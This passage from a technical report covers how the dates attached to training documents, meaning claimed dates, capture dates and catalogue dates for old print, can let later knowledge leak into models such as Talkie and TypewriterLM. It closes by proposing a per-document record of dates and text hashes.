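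A date-marked model is trained on text from every year, and marking a prompt 2018 only makes it more likely to answer from that year's text. It therefore cannot replace a model with a real cutoff in a backtest, where even a little training data about the outcome can improve the score.

The method can also make backdating worse if the developer uses claimed dates, because the blogger's edited forecast then enters training with a label that explicitly dates the 80% figure to March 2024. If the developer uses capture dates instead, the label says December, which is correct for the copy but too late for any text written in March.

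A label with both dates, such as "dated 3 March 2024, copied 1 December 2024", would be less misleading. A model might learn from such labels that pages with a long gap between the dates are poor evidence of what people knew on the earlier date. This would be harder to learn than the pattern in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Their mark reliably identified false statements, whereas most pages with a long gap are probably harmless.

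### Which date to sort by

Suppose a developer wants a model whose training data stops at the end of June 2024. The table shows how the choice of date affects three documents.

| Document | Sorted by claimed date | Sorted by capture date |
|---|---|---|
| The blogger's edited forecast, dated 3 March 2024 and first copied in this form on 1 December | Included, with its hindsight | Left out |
| An unaltered post, dated May 2024 and first copied in September | Included | Left out, although it existed in time |
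| An unaltered essay, dated 1998 and first copied in January 2024 | Included as text from 1998 | Included as text from 2024 |

Sorting pages by capture date can also mislead a model about when the remaining pages were written. If an essay from 1998 is dated 2024 because it was captured that year, the model could treat views from 1998 as current.

For a backtest, the capture date is the better choice because missing pages usually do less harm than leaked outcomes. But it only keeps out text written after the cutoff. A model trained on pages captured through the end of 2024 can still learn from the edited page that somebody gave the merger an 80% chance in March.

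Using both dates solves part of this problem. The developer can use the capture date to decide whether a document belongs in the training set, and the claimed date only to estimate when somebody wrote it. If the two dates are a day apart, there was little time for an unseen edit. A developer who cares about what people knew at each point in time could keep only pages with a gap of, say, 30 days or less. This would discard much of the web, since crawlers often find pages years after publication. It would suit news better than most other text.

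### Models trained on old print

Old print seems to avoid the problem of retroactive changes, because nobody can quietly edit a newspaper printed in 1925. Several groups have trained models only on such text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of these models, Talkie, as a "vintage" language model. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose that cutoff because American copyright on earlier works has expired.

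Later knowledge can still enter the training data through digital copies. A library may have the wrong date for a modern document, or an old text may come from a newer edition with an editor's introduction or footnotes. For example, a novel from 1850 might have an introduction from 1960 that explains how the author's reputation grew. If the catalogue gives the novel's date, it in effect backdates this hindsight annotation, and the introduction enters the training data as text from 1850.

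Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a classifier that looks for anachronisms in short runs of words. A document that mentions the "United Nations" as an organization, for instance, cannot come from 1930. The classifier judges whole documents, so it might miss a single modern footnote in a long book. If it caught the footnote, removing the book would also discard hundreds of pages of genuine old text.

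The filter did not catch everything. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed laws from the New Deal, his economic programme. The model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Turning scans into text also introduces errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional text-recognition software performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software based on language models makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text, so the researchers are developing their own recognition system for historical documents.

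The researchers also used modern models to make Talkie conversational. Its first training examples came from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but Claude models then judged its answers and took part in practice conversations. The researchers acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour. After this training, an earlier version answered in modern-style lists.

A second model, TypewriterLM, shows more exactly how a catalogue can mislead. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names, web addresses and publishers' details, and wrote the model's instruction data under a word rule like DatedGPT's.

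TypewriterLM nevertheless gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia was founded. Luo and colleagues traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalogue date for a book was its year of printing, but for a series it could be the year of the first volume, so every later volume could pass the filter. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. In both cases, the catalogue date was correct for the series.

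The researchers also asked several of these models about 1,744 historical events. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only answers that gave the right year and correct details beyond those in the question. The higher figure counts all answers with some correct detail.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Knew events before the cutoff | Knew events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
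| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2–1.2% | 0.0–0.1% |

The low figures in the last column are weaker evidence against leaks than they seem. A model that recalls only 6% of the events from before its cutoff date could have been trained on text about many later events that it can't recall. Talkie scores 0.0% by the strict standard, although it clearly has information about Roosevelt's presidency and, in an earlier run of the same test, correctly dated the New Deal to 1933. Larger models trained on the same data will probably reveal more of its leaks.

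Training on old print reduces a model's ability far more than a 2013 cutoff does. On a test of everyday reasoning, Talkie does about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern counterpart on FineWeb, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than this model on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

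The modern style of test questions also puts these models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48% to 41%.

Economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne have built another family of models, Ranke-4B. Luo and colleagues report that these models were trained on 80 billion tokens and have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A historian could compare the answers of models with cutoffs before and after a war. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, a post by the Zurich team, lists what such work needs, including systematic tests for anachronism and training data with firm time limits. The leaks in Talkie and TypewriterLM suggest that those tests should cover events just after the cutoff as well as famous later ones, since a series or a new edition can add text about either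 to the training data.

### Which version to keep

A dated collection may hold several versions of the same page, so developers have to choose between them. Their rules for doing so were mostly meant to save space. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping the most recently crawled of any near-identical pages. As a result, fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of pages in different languages, kept the longest version from each address, which reduced 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion. Like the rules for removing duplicates described earlier, both rules tend to discard the first report of a news story.

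The latest version of a page is usually the most accurate, since publishers correct errors and add facts. The first version is better evidence of what its writer knew at the time. Keeping every version preserves both, but it takes more storage and trains the model on the same sentences repeatedly. Li and colleagues accepted some repetition in TiC-LM by removing duplicates only within each month, because comparing months might have deleted pages in which "a few key facts have changed". Imperfect duplicate removal can leave many old versions in a collection anyway, as Cheng and colleagues found, but nobody has chosen those versions or recorded their dates.

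A developer can keep all versions of a page in an archive and choose which ones to train each model on. The extra storage may be modest for news. For the articles that Tsoukaladelis and colleagues followed, keeping both versions of each changed article would have increased the collection by about 27%. Adding only the changed paragraphs would have increased it less.

The best choice depends on what the model is for:

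- **A general assistant** should learn mainly from the latest versions. Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects wants the corrected page, and it rarely matters when the correction appeared. For questions about who knew what, the assistant could search an archive of earlier versions.
- **A forecaster in a backtest** should have the last version captured on or before the forecast date. The first version would be wrong here, because a person forecasting in June would have read a March article with any corrections made by then.
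- **A historian's tool** needs every version with its dates. The first version shows what a newspaper reported on the day, and the later ones show when its account changed.

Historians of language also use strictly dated text. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues trained models on modest collections of text from particular periods to study how words changed meaning. A modern introduction to an old book could distort such a study even if it contained no later facts, because it would use words in their modern senses. Choosing a version of an old book therefore includes choosing an edition, and each introduction and footnote should be dated to the edition in which it first appeared.

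### A record for each document

All of these choices would be easier if every document in a training set had a short record of its dates. The record needs the claimed date, the first and last capture of this exact text, a hash of the text, and a note on how somebody established the claimed date. The blogger's page would have two records:

| Field | Original forecast (30%) | Edited forecast (80%) |
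|---|---|---|
| Claimed date | 3 March 2024 | 3 March 2024 |
| First capture of this text | 1 April 2024 | 1 December 2024 |
| Last capture of this text | 1 April 2024 | 1 December 2024 |
| Hash of the extracted text | 7c41… | e09b… |
| How the claimed date was established | Date line on the page | Date line on the page |

If two records have the same address and claimed date but different hashes, the page changed without a new date. A developer who wants a June 2024 cutoff keeps only the texts first captured by then, which includes the 30% version and excludes the 80% one. If another crawler had found the original text again in October, the last capture of that text would move to October, and the edit would have to fall between then and December.

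The note on where a date came from matters most for books. It should show whether the source was the title page, a catalogue entry for the volume, a catalogue entry for the whole series, or a guess by software. With that note, Luo and colleagues could have set aside the volumes that had only a series date and checked them separately. For web pages, the note should identify the source of the date, such as the visible text, a label in the code or the web address. It could also record whether an independent timestamp supports the capture date.

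The record would take up little space. A typical hash needs 32 bytes, three dates need at most 24, and a code for the source of the claimed date needs one. For the 41.4 billion documents that remained in CuraWeb after duplicate removal, that comes to about 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Many collections already include part of this information. FineWeb, for example, records crawl dates. If a developer cannot find a claimed date, leaving that field empty is better than filling it with the crawl date, because later users could not tell the two apart.
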